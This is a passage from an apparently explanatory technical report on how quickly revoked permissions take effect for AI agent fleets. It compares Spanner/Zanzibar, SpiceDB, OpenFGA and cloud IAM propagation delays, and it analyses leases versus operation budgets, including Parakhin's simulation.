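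Google measured availability with replayed requests rather than directly from live traffic, because some applications set short deadlines or cancel their requests. Test programs replayed a small sample of real requests with longer time limits, adjusting each token so that it was as old at replay as it had been in the original request. Google then averaged the success rates across its clusters over 90 days.

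Google's published availability figure doesn't measure how often fresh checks would fail for a company whose gateway gives up after half a second. Google's definition counts a Recent check that takes 14 seconds as a success, but by then the gateway would have refused the operation or let it through unchecked. The definition also excludes requests with deadlines as short as the gateway's.

The difference is clearest while Spanner elects a leader. Nearby replicas can keep answering Safe checks from the data they have, but a check that needs the old leader has to wait. If the construction company's gateways demanded the latest permissions for every check, its whole fleet could stop for up to 10 seconds, and Google's statistics might not count this as a failure.

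Agents also make many checks per task, so a small failure rate per check becomes a larger one per task. If one check in 100,000 fails and failures are independent, a task with 400 checks has a 0.4 percent chance of at least one failure. Real failures cluster, so they would affect fewer tasks, but each more severely. The gateway's own time limit matters far more. If it gave up after 76 milliseconds, about one percent of Recent checks would time out, and 98 percent of tasks with 400 of them would have at least one timeout.

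### Calculating the delay

The cost to an agent depends on how many of its checks must be fresh. Let *p* be that share, *L*ₛ the mean latency of an ordinary check and *L*_f the mean latency of a fresh one. The mean latency over all checks is

*L* = (1 − *p*) *L*ₛ + *p* *L*_f.

If a task makes *n* checks one after another, and each takes *L* on average, the total averages *nL*, however much the individual times vary. Percentiles don't add up this way, and Azul Systems' *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Misery* (2019) warns against averaging them.

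Google published percentiles but not means, so both latencies here are estimates. Three milliseconds is a reasonable, if slightly low, value for *L*ₛ. The percentiles put the mean for Recent checks between 4 and 32 milliseconds, not counting what the slowest one percent adds. The table below shows the total time for 400 checks in sequence, using 30 milliseconds for a Recent check and 100, from Google Cloud's example, for a check that must reach a leader across the Atlantic.

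| Share of fresh checks | Fresh check takes 30 ms | Fresh check takes 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| 10% | 2.3 s | 5.1 s |
| 50% | 6.6 s | 20.6 s |
| 100% | 12 s | 40 s |

If one percent of the checks are fresh, roughly the share in Google's 2018 traffic, they add less than half a second to the whole task. If all of them are fresh and the leader is distant, total checking time rises from about one second to 40 seconds.

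A search works differently, because it runs its checks at the same time. Pang and colleagues report that a service such as Drive often makes tens to hundreds of checks for a single page of results, and the page has to wait for the slowest one. The mean then says little. If each of 300 checks has a one percent chance of needing a distant trip, the chance that at least one needs it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

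Even when only one check in a hundred is fresh, nearly every search that makes 300 checks waits for a round trip to a distant server. Making all 300 checks fresh would slow the typical search only a little more, if the servers could handle the load. In practice, fresh checks would cluster in searches over recently edited documents, so more of the other searches would stay fast.

The same arithmetic applies to Safe checks. One percent of them take longer than 15 milliseconds, so about 95 percent of searches with 300 checks include at least one check that slow. More generally, Azul Systems says that most page loads include at least one server response as slow as the 99th percentile.

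### Would agents need more fresh checks?

Google's figures describe its services in 2018, so what follows about agents is inference.

Fleets would probably have a much higher share of fresh checks than people do. A person typically opens a document hours or days after its last edit, when its token is long past the 10-second boundary. In the construction company's fleet, one worker saves a price summary, a second reads it two seconds later, and a third reads it two seconds after that, so the checks for both reads count as Recent. The save also required a check at the latest snapshot. If a fleet writes about as often as it reads, at least half its checks are fresh, even if every document it reads is old.

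A higher share of fresh checks also means more load. At the 2018 peak, one percent of all checks was about 42,000 a second. Half would have been 2.1 million a second, many of them sent to leaders in one part of the United States. Google Cloud says the timestamp exchange takes the leader little work, but checks at many different recent times can share fewer cached results, so the database would also have more work.

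The counterargument is that agents are already slow, so the checks add relatively little delay. An agent that consults a language model before each operation may need three seconds per step. Four hundred steps then take 20 minutes, and 400 distant checks add only 40 seconds, about 3 percent. A tenth of a second matters far more to a person waiting for search results than to this fleet. Checking time dominates only when an agent runs a script that makes hundreds of calls without consulting the model.

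For most model-driven work, the delay of a fresh check is a weak reason to accept old permissions. Availability is a better reason, because a fresh check depends on a leader that may be unreachable. Whether a company should accept that dependence varies with the action, such as reading a drawing or paying a deposit.

### Making revocations wait instead

Golab's inequality implies that either the check or the revocation has to wait for the network. So far the wait has fallen on the check, but Spanner now lets its customers move it to the revocation. A read lease lets a region serve the latest data without contacting the leader, but the leader then has to contact every region with a lease whenever it handles a write. Google Cloud's *Read lease* puts the added write delay at one round trip between the leader and the farthest region with a lease, and gives an access control system as an example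 of a good use. The feature became generally available on 23 September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Spanner release notes*, well after the Zanzibar paper was published.

Zanzibar's peak rates show why it is attractive to add the trip to a distant region to writes instead of checks. If each trip takes 100 milliseconds, adding one to each of 25,000 writes per second would add 2,500 seconds of waiting, spread over all the writers, for every second of operation. Adding one to each of 4.2 million checks per second would add 420,000 seconds. For the construction company, the administrator's revocation might take a quarter of a second instead of an eighth, and after that every gateway with a lease would refuse the contractor's agents without a distant trip.

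*Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025) presents a research system in which chosen replicas answer reads locally, even while writes are in progress. A write commits only after it has reached a majority of all replicas and every chosen one. A chosen replica that has received an unfinished write can hold a read briefly until it receives the outcome. On wide-area clusters with a moderate number of writes, average reads were 5.6 to 13.1 times faster than under earlier methods, and write speed was comparable.

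Hu and colleagues call the wait for every chosen replica an "unavoidable penalty" of local reads. They expect it to be small when none of those replicas is far away, since a write has to reach a majority anyway. But a global permission service needs faraway replicas among those chosen, because its distant gateways gain most from local answers.

The more serious drawback appears when a replica slows down. *Ditto* (Panas, 2026) tested this on five machines, with network delays set to match those between five Amazon data centres in North America and Europe. In one arrangement, the four machines closest to the leader could each answer reads alone. In the other, every read had to consult two machines. Panas then added 600 milliseconds to all messages reaching one of the four. Writes took 640 milliseconds in the first arrangement, because each had to wait for the slow machine, and 222 milliseconds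 in the second. Before the slowdown, however, reads took 50 milliseconds in the second arrangement, while local reads in the first took almost no time.

In a permission service, those writes would include revocations. One slow replica in Asia could delay the contractor's removal everywhere, including at gateways in the same building as the leader. If the replica stops responding, the leader has to cancel its lease or wait for it to expire, so a short lease limits how long a broken region can delay a revocation. Ditto can switch between the two arrangements while it runs. The switch took a few seconds in the test, but Panas set its timing by hand, and a real service would first have to detect the slow replica.

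Moving the wait to writes also works less well if permissions change constantly. Google Cloud warns that read leases make writes hold their locks longer, which hurts when many writes compete for the same data. AI products can create this kind of write load by importing permissions from other systems. OpenAI, for instance, copies the permissions of documents that users connect to ChatGPT, such as those in Google Drive. AuthZed, which supplies the permission service, reports very large volumes of writes as documents arrive and their permissions change. A guest article published by Docker puts the scale at 37 billion documents for 5 million users. Under that load, an urgent revocation competes with a stream of routine updates, and each write would also have to wait for the farthest region.

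## What other permission services promise: SpiceDB, OpenFGA and the cloud providers

Google runs Zanzibar only for its own services, so the construction company would need another way to control freshness. It could run an open-source permission service built on the same ideas, such as SpiceDB or OpenFGA. Both let a gateway choose how fresh each check must be, and with their default settings a revocation takes effect within seconds. The company could also rely on the access management of the cloud where its agents run. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft don't offer this per-check choice, and they document that some removals can take hours to take effect.

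### SpiceDB

SpiceDB accepts a consistency setting with each request, and AuthZed's *Consistency* describes four of them.

If the gateway doesn't specify a consistency level, a check runs with `minimize_latency`, and SpiceDB picks the snapshot whose results are most likely to be in its cache. Like Zanzibar, it rounds snapshots to fixed steps, and AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency* gives 5 seconds as the default step. Operators can lengthen the delay before a revocation takes effect by letting SpiceDB use a snapshot past the end of its step, or by having it read older data that nearby database replicas can serve. With a 5-second delay, an agent making 100 calls a second can make about 500 successful calls after its access is revoked.

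With `at_least_as_fresh`, the gateway sends a ZedToken, and SpiceDB may use any data at least as recent as the token. Zanzibar handles zookies the same way.

The `fully_consistent` setting bypasses the cache and reads the newest data in the database. SpiceDB fixes the snapshot when the call begins, so a revocation that commits while the check is running does not affect the answer. This still satisfies linearizability, which only requires a read to reflect writes that completed before it began. AuthZed warns that the setting slows checks dramatically and recommends it for low-volume administrative work.

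The last setting, `at_exact_snapshot`, uses the token's snapshot even if newer data exists. This keeps a long list of results consistent from one page to the next. But an agent that pages through ten thousand drawings this way keeps the permissions it started with, even if someone revokes them halfway through. AuthZed recommends the setting only for short paging jobs. The request fails once SpiceDB has deleted the old data.

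#### Where to keep a ZedToken

Zanzibar's protocol stores a new token when the content changes. AuthZed recommends also storing one whenever somebody gains or loses access. If the administrator removes the contractor from a single drawing, the application saves the removal's token with that drawing, and every later check on the drawing takes the removal into account. The contractor's agents then lose access even to the old version, which Zanzibar's protocol would let them keep reading for a while.

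AuthZed says that when a document inherits its permissions, the application must refer to the parent, in this case the folder. The token from the removal should therefore be stored with the folder, so a single write can cover the 10,000 documents inside it. But the gateway then has to look up the folder's token on every read, from an up-to-date copy of the application's own database. If it reads from a replica that has not received the new token, the check can still use the old permission.

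AuthZed also suggests returning the token to the client, which then includes it in later requests. This works for a user who has just shared a document and wants to see the result. It doesn't help with a revocation, because the administrator's client receives the token but the contractor's agents make the later requests.

#### Databases without Spanner's clocks

SpiceDB runs on several databases, which AuthZed says include Spanner and CockroachDB, an open-source database inspired by Spanner. A ZedToken protects content only if the database records changes in the right order, as Spanner does.

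A database with a single primary server has little trouble with this because that server puts all commits in one sequence. In a database spread over many machines with ordinary clocks, the error from Judd's example can still occur. If a slow clock gives the move of a new document into a folder an earlier timestamp than the contractor's removal, a snapshot at a time between those timestamps lets the contractor read the document. The move's token does not prevent this because it only requires a snapshot at least as recent as the move.

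A permission service can avoid the error by making every permission change also update one shared record. The database has to apply updates to the same record one at a time, so the later change gets the later timestamp. But the changes then have to wait for one another, which would be a problem for a company that imports permissions on OpenAI's scale.

### OpenFGA

OpenFGA, another open-source service inspired by Zanzibar, has two consistency settings for queries. According to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, the default, `MINIMIZE_LATENCY`, uses a cache where possible, while `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` skips the cache and reads the database. OpenFGA comes with its caches turned off, so every query has strong consistency under either setting until an operator turns them on. A new installation therefore behaves differently from SpiceDB, although their default settings sound similar.

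That makes the guarantee easy to lose. Suppose the company's developers test their gateway without a cache, see revocations apply at once, and never specify a consistency setting. A year later, an operator turns on the cache to reduce load on the database. The gateway now accepts stale permissions, even though nobody has changed its code. A payment gateway should therefore request `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` from the start, even though it makes no difference until the cache is on.

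OpenFGA can cache parts of a check, such as whether Anne owns a document, and the results of database queries, such as the members of a group. Each cache has its own TTL, and the two can add up because the cached answer to part of a check may be based on a cached query result. With both TTLs set to ten seconds, a removed contractor could pass checks for almost twenty seconds. Operators can add a cache controller that periodically looks for recent writes and discards outdated entries, but the cache can still return old answers between runs.

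OpenFGA has no consistency token, though as of 7 September 2026 the project was considering one for a future release. It suggests that applications store the time of each document's last change and request `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` if the document changed less than one cache TTL ago. The documentation's sample code reverses the two branches, using the cache for a document that has just changed and skipping it for one that changed long ago. A developer who copies it gets stale permissions in the first case and needlessly slow checks in the second.

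Even with the branches in the correct order, a timestamp on each document doesn't reflect every revocation. For example, removing the contractor from a group doesn't change any document's timestamp unless the application updates every document the group can read. The effect of `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` can also vary, because OpenFGA lets developers who write their own adapter for a multi-region database decide what the setting does.

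### How long the cloud providers take

An agent that uses cloud storage or a cloud database also depends on the provider's own access management, whatever permission service the company adds.

#### AWS

AWS keeps the original Identity and Access Management (IAM) records for all its commercial regions in northern Virginia, and each region authorizes requests from its own read-only copy. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale*, last corrected in March 2023, says a change takes "several seconds or longer" to reach the copies. It attributes the design to the load, which was more than half a billion calls a second. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* adds that a change may stay invisible until cached data times out, and gives no upper limit on the delay.

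An administrator who removes a permission from a role and then reads the role back can easily be misled. They see the new version at once, because both requests go to the original records, but a storage service in Frankfurt may still be accepting requests from the contractor's agents.

When AWS regions lose contact with one another, each region continues to authorize requests, possibly without the latest permission changes, and can issue new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. Changes can also be slow to spread without such a break, as they were on 18 December 2023. The AWS notice in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reported delays for recently updated users and policies and no effect on existing ones. During those delays, an agent could have kept its access for longer than usual after somebody revoked it.

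AWS advises customers to keep permission changes out of the critical parts of their applications. For new work, it offers session policies, which restrict an agent when it takes on a role. The agent can do only what both the role and the policy allow, and the policy applies at once because the role has already reached every region. The company could use session policies to give each worker narrow permissions from the start, but not to withdraw permissions from a session that is already running.

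#### Google Cloud and Microsoft

On Google Cloud, the delay depends on whether the administrator changes a policy or a group's membership. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, updated on 3 August 2026, says that a policy change typically takes 2 minutes but can take 7 minutes or longer. A change in group membership typically takes several minutes but can take hours or longer. Removing somebody from a group is generally slower than adding them, and changes involving nested groups are slower still. *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating*, from the biomedical research platform Terra, reports waits of a couple of minutes, and in rare cases a few hours, when users created or shared workspaces.

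To revoke access urgently, the administrator should therefore edit the policy itself, for instance by adding a rule that names the contractor's agents and denies them access. If the company has to use groups, adding the agents to a group that the policy denies should work faster than removing them from one that it allows.

Azure can take up to 10 minutes to apply a role change, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC*. Users can speed this up by signing out and back in, and programs can do so by refreshing their access token. That helps someone waiting for new access, but the contractor's agents have no reason to do it.

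Programs on Azure often run under a managed identity, which Azure supplies so that developers don't have to store a password. Azure caches information about these identities for around 24 hours, and changes to their groups or roles may not take effect for several hours. An agent with a managed identity can therefore keep its old access far longer than a human employee can.

#### Measured delays for deleted keys

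An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to identify itself. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (May 2026), measured how long Google's deleted keys keep working. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of about 16.

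The keys stopped working gradually. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. A single refused request therefore doesn't show that a key has stopped working everywhere, since another server may still accept it. Leon also ran five trials from three regions simultaneously. The machine in Asia had the lowest success rate, although one might expect the delay to grow with distance from the United States. Leon could not explain the pattern from outside Google and noted that requests from a region don't necessarily go to servers there.

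Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. Newer keys for Gemini models lasted about a minute, and keys for service accounts, which are identities for programs, lasted about 5 seconds. For AWS, Leon cites Eduard Agavriloae's finding of a 4-second delay before deleted access keys stop working. Google first declined to change the behaviour of its older keys, then reopened Leon's report on 22 May 2026 as a highest-priority bug. Leon advises assuming that a deletion takes 30 minutes and watching the key's usage during that time.

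| Service | Freshness control | Default | Documented or measured delay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiceDB | setting on each request, ZedTokens | cached snapshot | about 5 seconds, documented | undated |
| OpenFGA | setting on each request, no token | database read, caches off | depends on the cache settings once caching is on | September 2026 |
| AWS roles and policies | none per check | regional copy | several seconds or longer, documented | March 2023 |
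| AWS access keys | none per check | regional copy | 4 seconds, measured | cited in May 2026 |
| Google Cloud policies | none per check | eventual consistency | typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer, documented | August 2026 |
| Google Cloud groups | none per check | eventual consistency | typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer, documented | August 2026 |
| Google API keys | none per check | gradual deletion | 8 to 23 minutes, median 16, measured | May 2026 |
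| Newer Gemini keys | none per check | gradual deletion | about 1 minute, measured | May 2026 |
| Google service account keys | none per check | gradual deletion | about 5 seconds, measured | May 2026 |
| Azure roles | new sign-in or refreshed token | cached roles | up to 10 minutes, documented | undated |
| Azure managed identities | none per check | cache of about 24 hours | several hours, documented | undated |

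### The case against instant propagation

Faster propagation would shorten these delays, but it would also spread mistakes faster. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy change reached every Google Cloud region within seconds and disrupted Google's services around the world for about three hours. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google's full incident report as reprinted by its customer Ventrata, explains how it happened.

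The failure began in Service Control, which checks each request to Google's APIs against policies and usage quotas. On 29 May, Google added a feature to it and released the new code one region at a time. The gradual release didn't reveal the bug, because the faulty code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy of that kind entered the database with some fields unintentionally blank. The database copied it to all regions within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

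Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40. But in one large region, the restarting servers overloaded the database they depended on, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's preliminary report (2025) lists Gmail, Drive and Google Cloud's Identity and Access Management among the affected products, so an administrator may have been unable to revoke someone's access that morning.

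Google concluded that it should roll out data globally in steps, with enough time to detect errors, even when the business needs near-instant consistency. It also planned to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when one of its checks stops working. Both policies make sense for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour does little harm. But if the contractor's removal were rolled out gradually, the contractor would still have access in regions it had not yet reached, and failing open could let payments through unchecked.

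Revocations should probably roll out faster than general policy changes. A policy change can introduce any kind of rule, and its effects are hard to predict. A revocation only removes access from a named person or agent, so it can have a small fixed format, such as an identifier and a time. A mistaken revocation usually directly harms only whoever it names. A permission service could therefore send revocations everywhere at once and release other changes region by region.

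The fast route would need its own safeguards. A malformed revocation could crash every gateway, just as the blank fields crashed Service Control, and a revocation that names the wrong group could stop the company's whole fleet within seconds. The service should reject malformed revocations before sending them, and require a second approval when a revocation affects more than a set number of agents. Engineers could also send harmless test revocations every day, because the code that failed in June had never run in production before.

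### What these services do not cover

Most permission services were designed for people and long-lived resources. Zanzibar identifies every user by a number from Google's account system, while SpiceDB treats users like any other object. In AuthZed's sample schema, each API key belongs to a user and can view any post that user can view. The construction company could register each of its twenty workers as a key of the contractor. Once the administrator removes the contractor, all twenty lose access at their next sufficiently fresh check.

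The cloud providers' delays are acceptable for permissions that rarely change. But a fleet may create a worker with its own role for a job that takes five minutes. Azure can take up to ten minutes to apply a change, so the role might take effect only after the job should have ended, and remain in effect after the company has deleted it.

The protocols that connect agents don't fill these gaps. AuthZed's *Agentic AI is not Secure* (2025) examines the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them to each other. Both leave authorization largely to developers. A2A has no mechanism for clearing cached permissions across a group of agents, so one agent may keep using permissions that have already ended elsewhere. AuthZed sells a permission service, so it has a commercial interest in pointing this out, but a company that connects agents through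 A2A does have to build or buy that mechanism itself.

SpiceDB, OpenFGA and the cloud providers' access management also can't control a token that another system has issued. Suppose the payment provider issued a worker a token, and the provider's gateway verifies only the signature and expiry time. Removing the contractor from SpiceDB doesn't affect that token, and `fully_consistent` checks don't help, because the gateway never queries SpiceDB. The worker can keep paying deposits until the provider learns of the revocation or the token expires.

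## Limiting stale authority by time or by number of operations

Even where a gateway accepts tokens without checking with the permission service, the company can limit the damage by issuing authority that expires automatically. A lease expires after a set time, and an operation budget after a set number of operations. Budgets give a firmer limit when an agent's speed is unpredictable, but their advantage is smaller than the published figures suggest.

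### From leases to short-lived tokens

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed time-limited authority for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. The server grants a computer a lease on a file for, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server won't change the file without the leaseholder's approval, so the holder can use its copy without contacting the server. If somebody wants to change the file, the server sends every holder a request to give up its copy. If a holder doesn't respond, the server waits until that lease expires. The method also covers permissions, since a computer that opens a file from its own copy needs information about who may open it.

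Under such a lease, a revocation leaves no residual operations, which are operations an agent still completes after the revocation at the source. The revocation instead takes longer to finish, as it does with Spanner's read leases.

With most agent tokens, by contrast, the permission service records a revocation at once, but the token stays valid until its TTL (time to live) runs out. Gray and Cheriton describe the same arrangement in the domain name system, where a server sets how long others may keep its answer but may change the data in the meantime. People now commonly use "lease" for both arrangements.

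Short leases added little traffic on Gray and Cheriton's file server. A ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what checking every read required, and total server traffic was within 5 percent of what leases that never expire would have produced. The computers using that server each made less than one read a second. An agent that makes 100 calls a second would renew a ten-second lease only once per thousand calls.

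The tokens agents use today typically last much longer. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens under OAuth, the common standard for letting a program act for a user, and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. At 100 calls a second, a one-hour token allows up to 360,000 residual operations.

Long-lived tokens also outlast the tasks they were issued for. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, imagines 100 agents that finish two-minute tasks while holding 15-minute tokens. If each agent runs 1,000 tasks a day, it calculates, the tokens stay valid for a daily total of 21,666 agent-hours after their tasks have ended. An agent working on one task at a time can finish only 720 a day, so the total should be at most 15,600, but that still gives a thief a lot of time to use tokens nobody needs. The Alliance recommends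 tokens that expire with the task. An agent that needs longer can renew its token a limited number of times, but renewal can't add permissions.

Delegation needs its own rule because a worker's token could otherwise expire after the delegating agent's token. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lets an agent shorten but never extend the lifetime of the authority it delegates. The issuer has to compare expiry times rather than durations. If an orchestrating agent creates a worker 55 seconds into its own 60-second token and the worker gets a new 60-second token, the worker's token expires 55 seconds after the orchestrator's.

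### Counting operations instead of seconds

An operation budget limits what an agent does between two checks, however long that takes. Parakhin describes it as follows.

1. The permission service issues a credential that is good for *n* operations.
2. Each operation reduces the count by one.
3. When the count reaches zero, the agent asks the permission service for a new credential.
4. If the administrator has revoked the permission in the meantime, the service refuses.

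Suppose the agent has used *k* of its *n* operations when its permission is revoked. It can perform only the remaining *n* − *k*, which is never more than *n*. A faster agent is refused sooner but gets no extra operations. Parakhin borrows the scheme from graphics processors, whose cores work on local copies of data and synchronise only at certain points in a program.

Parakhin compares budgets with three methods whose limits depend on the agent's speed. Let *v* be that speed in operations per unit of time, and *d* the network delay.

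With immediate invalidation, the permission service sends the agent's side a message as soon as somebody revokes the permission. The agent can perform up to *v* × *d* operations before the message arrives.

With periodic checks, the agent's side verifies every *c* units of time that the permission still stands. In the worst case, the revocation comes just after a check, so the next check starts *c* later and the refusal takes another *d* to arrive. An agent that performs *v* operations per unit of time can therefore perform *v* × (*d* + *c*) operations after the revocation.

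With a lease, the worst case is a revocation just after a renewal. An agent that performs operations at rate *v* can then perform *v* × TTL more before the lease expires.

These are maximums. If revocations come at random moments, an agent will on average be halfway through its lease or budget, so it performs about half as many operations after the revocation.

The budget's limit also depends on an assumption about the permission service. Each renewal has to read the current permissions, and with default settings many services don't. Suppose the renewal check uses a snapshot that is *s* seconds old. The service will then keep renewing the budget for *s* seconds after the revocation, and the last renewal allows another *n* operations. The limit becomes

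*v* × *s* + *n*.

With SpiceDB's default step of 5 seconds, an agent making 100 calls a second could perform 550 operations on a budget of 50. The total again depends on the agent's speed, and the budget accounts for less than a tenth of it. A gateway that renews budgets through SpiceDB should therefore use the `fully_consistent` setting, or send the token from the revocation if that token is available.

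### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin tested the four methods in a simulator that divides time into steps called ticks, and ran each method ten times in each scenario. The settings differ a good deal between scenarios.

| Setting | Banking | Customer records | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Speed | each agent acts in half of all ticks | 100 operations per tick | bursts of 12 operations per tick |
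| Network delay | 10 ticks | 5 ticks | 10 ticks |
| Check interval | 40 ticks | 23 ticks | 10 ticks |
| Lease TTL | 120 ticks | 60 ticks | 3,000 ticks |
| Operation budget | 60 | 50 | 100 |

In the banking scenario, the permission service revokes a payment agent's authority at tick 100, along with the authority the agent has passed down a three-level chain. In the customer records scenario, a single fast agent copies sales data and loses its permission at the start. In the anomaly scenario, one agent suddenly speeds up, and software that scores the agents' behaviour automatically revokes that agent's permissions.

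The average numbers of residual operations were:

| Method | Limit | Banking | Customer records | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate invalidation | *v* × *d* | 14.9 | 500 | 108 |
| Periodic checks | *v* × (*d* + *c*) | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Lease | *v* × TTL | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Operation budget | *n* | 32.3 | 50 | 16.0 |

The figures for customer records come from one agent working at a constant speed, so all ten runs gave the same numbers. The figures show that the simulator's arithmetic is correct, but they aren't evidence about how real agents behave.

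Parakhin reports an exact match between formula and simulation for periodic checks, but the calculation uses a delay of 1 tick instead of the 5 listed in the scenario's settings. With 5 ticks, the formula gives 2,800.

The same problem may explain the strangest result, that periodic checks beat immediate invalidation tenfold in the anomaly scenario. Parakhin attributes this to a check that happened to come soon after the revocation, while the invalidation message was still travelling. But the agent under periodic checks learned of the revocation within about two ticks, although a message in that scenario takes ten. The simulator apparently doesn't apply the full network delay to periodic checks. Ten more ticks at 12 operations each would have added 120 operations and made periodic checks slightly worse than immediate invalidation.

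The four methods had similar results in the banking scenario, which Parakhin attributes to the agents' low speed. The lease also benefited from lucky timing. The revocation came at tick 100, when a 120-tick lease issued at the start had only 20 ticks left. If the lease had just been renewed, the agents could have kept working for the remaining 100 ticks of the run, performing about 150 residual operations at the same speed instead of 30.

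The banking results also show a weakness of budgets. The longest time an agent kept using stale authority averaged 37 ticks with a budget, against 10 to 23 with the other methods. An agent that acts every other tick needs 120 ticks to use up 60 operations. An agent that has finished its job may never use them up, and its credential could still work a year later. A budget therefore also needs an expiry time, so that the credential lapses at whichever limit it reaches first.

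### Where the 120-fold gain comes from

Parakhin's main result is that residual operations fell from 6,000 with a 60-tick lease to 50 with a budget of 50 operations, a factor of 120. But the agent performed 100 operations per tick, so it used up its budget every half tick, which means the budget also checked the permission 120 times as often as the lease did.

A lease with a TTL of *n*/*v*, here half a tick, gives the same limit:

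*v* × (*n*/*v*) = *n*.

The 184-fold gain in the anomaly scenario is even less informative. Leases lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire before it ended. A longer simulation would have produced a larger gain.

A budget adjusts to the agent's speed, whereas the company has to know *v* in advance to choose a TTL of *n*/*v*. Suppose it sets a half-second lease for agents that make 100 calls a second, and one of them writes a script that makes 1,000 calls a second. The lease then allows 500 residual operations, while a budget of 50 still allows 50. The company could get a similar guarantee from a lease if its gateways capped each agent's speed, since an agent limited to 100 calls a second can't make more than 50 in half a second.

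Clock differences and network delay are also a problem for very short leases. Gray and Cheriton subtract both from the useful life of a lease. If a half-second token takes 50 milliseconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by 100 milliseconds, the agent can count on only 350 milliseconds. A budget that limits the number of operations does not require a clock.

Frequent renewals slow an agent down, however. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2 percent for a 50-operation budget and 10 percent for a 10-operation budget, but these figures are the share of operations that trigger a renewal, not the time lost. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls a second and waits 100 milliseconds for each renewal. With a budget of 50, it works for half a second and then waits a tenth of a second, which slows it to about 83 calls a second. With a budget of 10, it waits as long as it works, so its speed falls by half.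 The agent can avoid the wait by requesting the next budget when it has ten operations left, but the maximum number of operations it can run on stale permissions then rises by ten.

Operation budgets cause even more trouble during outages. When the permission service is unreachable, an agent has to stop once its budget is empty, even if nobody has revoked its permission. At 100 calls a second, the fast agent would use up a budget of 50 in half a second, so it would stop during the ten seconds that Spanner may need to elect a new leader. An agent with a 60-second lease would often work through the same outage without interruption.

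How much the choice between a lease and an operation budget matters depends on how fast agents make calls. Deochake ran five workers on the language model GPT-4o-mini, which together made 175 tool calls in 44.7 seconds, or about 0.8 calls per worker per second. At that speed, a 60-second lease allows each worker about 47 residual operations, nearly the same as a budget of 50. Budgets are therefore most useful for agents that run scripts, which can make calls faster, and for gateways that can't identify those agents in advance.

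### Budgets in a fleet

Parakhin's limit applies to one agent and one permission, and his simulations had at most ten agents. If 200 agents each have a budget of 50 operations, together they can perform up to 10,000 operations after the permission is revoked. If they have separate budgets of that size for documents, payments and translation, the total can reach 30,000. With a budget of 50 each, the contractor's twenty workers could pay up to 1,000 deposits after a revocation.

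The company could instead divide one budget of 50 operations among the 200 agents, but most agents would get none unless it accepted a higher total.

Agents that create other agents can multiply a budget without breaking any rule that applies to each agent separately. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full grant, they can spend 200 units together while staying within their individual limits. Zhu and Wang's protocol divides the original agent's remaining budget between the successors and retires the original in the same step.

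#### Who keeps the count

The gateway rather than the agent has to count operations against the budget, because the agent could keep a copy of an unused credential. But the contractor's worker may reach the payment system through any of four gateways, and if each counts separately, a credential for 50 operations allows 200.

The gateways could share a single counter. Zhou and Zhang point out that checking the remaining quantity and reserving part of it must then be one indivisible step, or two agents can both take the last unit. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, with such a step, a task never exceeds its budget, no matter how many agents share the work or how often they retry. The proof covers one task at a time, so someone who splits a large purchase into ten tasks, each with its own budget, can still exceed what the company meant to allow.

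For revocation, though, a shared counter loses much of its advantage. If the gateway has to contact a central service before every operation, it could also check there whether the permission still stands. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does both in one place. Its ledger orders revocations and the start of each operation, so no operation can begin after its permission is revoked. The only residual operations are those already under way, but every operation requires a call to the ledger. That overhead makes sense for a payment but would be heavy for reading a drawing.

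Xu and colleagues built the ledger mainly because an agent can repeat an action even when each token works only once. In their example, a user confirms a $500 transfer, the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost. The agent requests another token, receives it and pays a second time. In 10,152 test runs with three families of language models, uncertain outcomes often led agents to repeat a call. The ledger therefore counts uses of the user's confirmation instead of the token.

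Gateways can avoid contacting a central service for each operation if each holds its own share of the budget. Five gateways with ten operations each can work independently, and the total stays within 50. But one gateway may run out while another has plenty left, and moving operations between them takes coordination. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that this drawback is unavoidable. Suppose one operation remains and the link between two gateways breaks. Neither can tell whether the other has used the operation, so if both are allowed to use it, they may use it twice. Someone has to assign it to one of them before the link breaks.

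The same paper describes how refunds can break a limit that looks safe. A coordinator with authority for two payments assigns one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment request but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns A's payment to B, which makes it. Then A's original request goes through, and the fleet has made three payments with authority for two. Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps an operation charged against the budget until there is proof of whether it happened. A timeout doesn't count as proof, so some of the budget may stay blocked for good.

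### The most damaging operations

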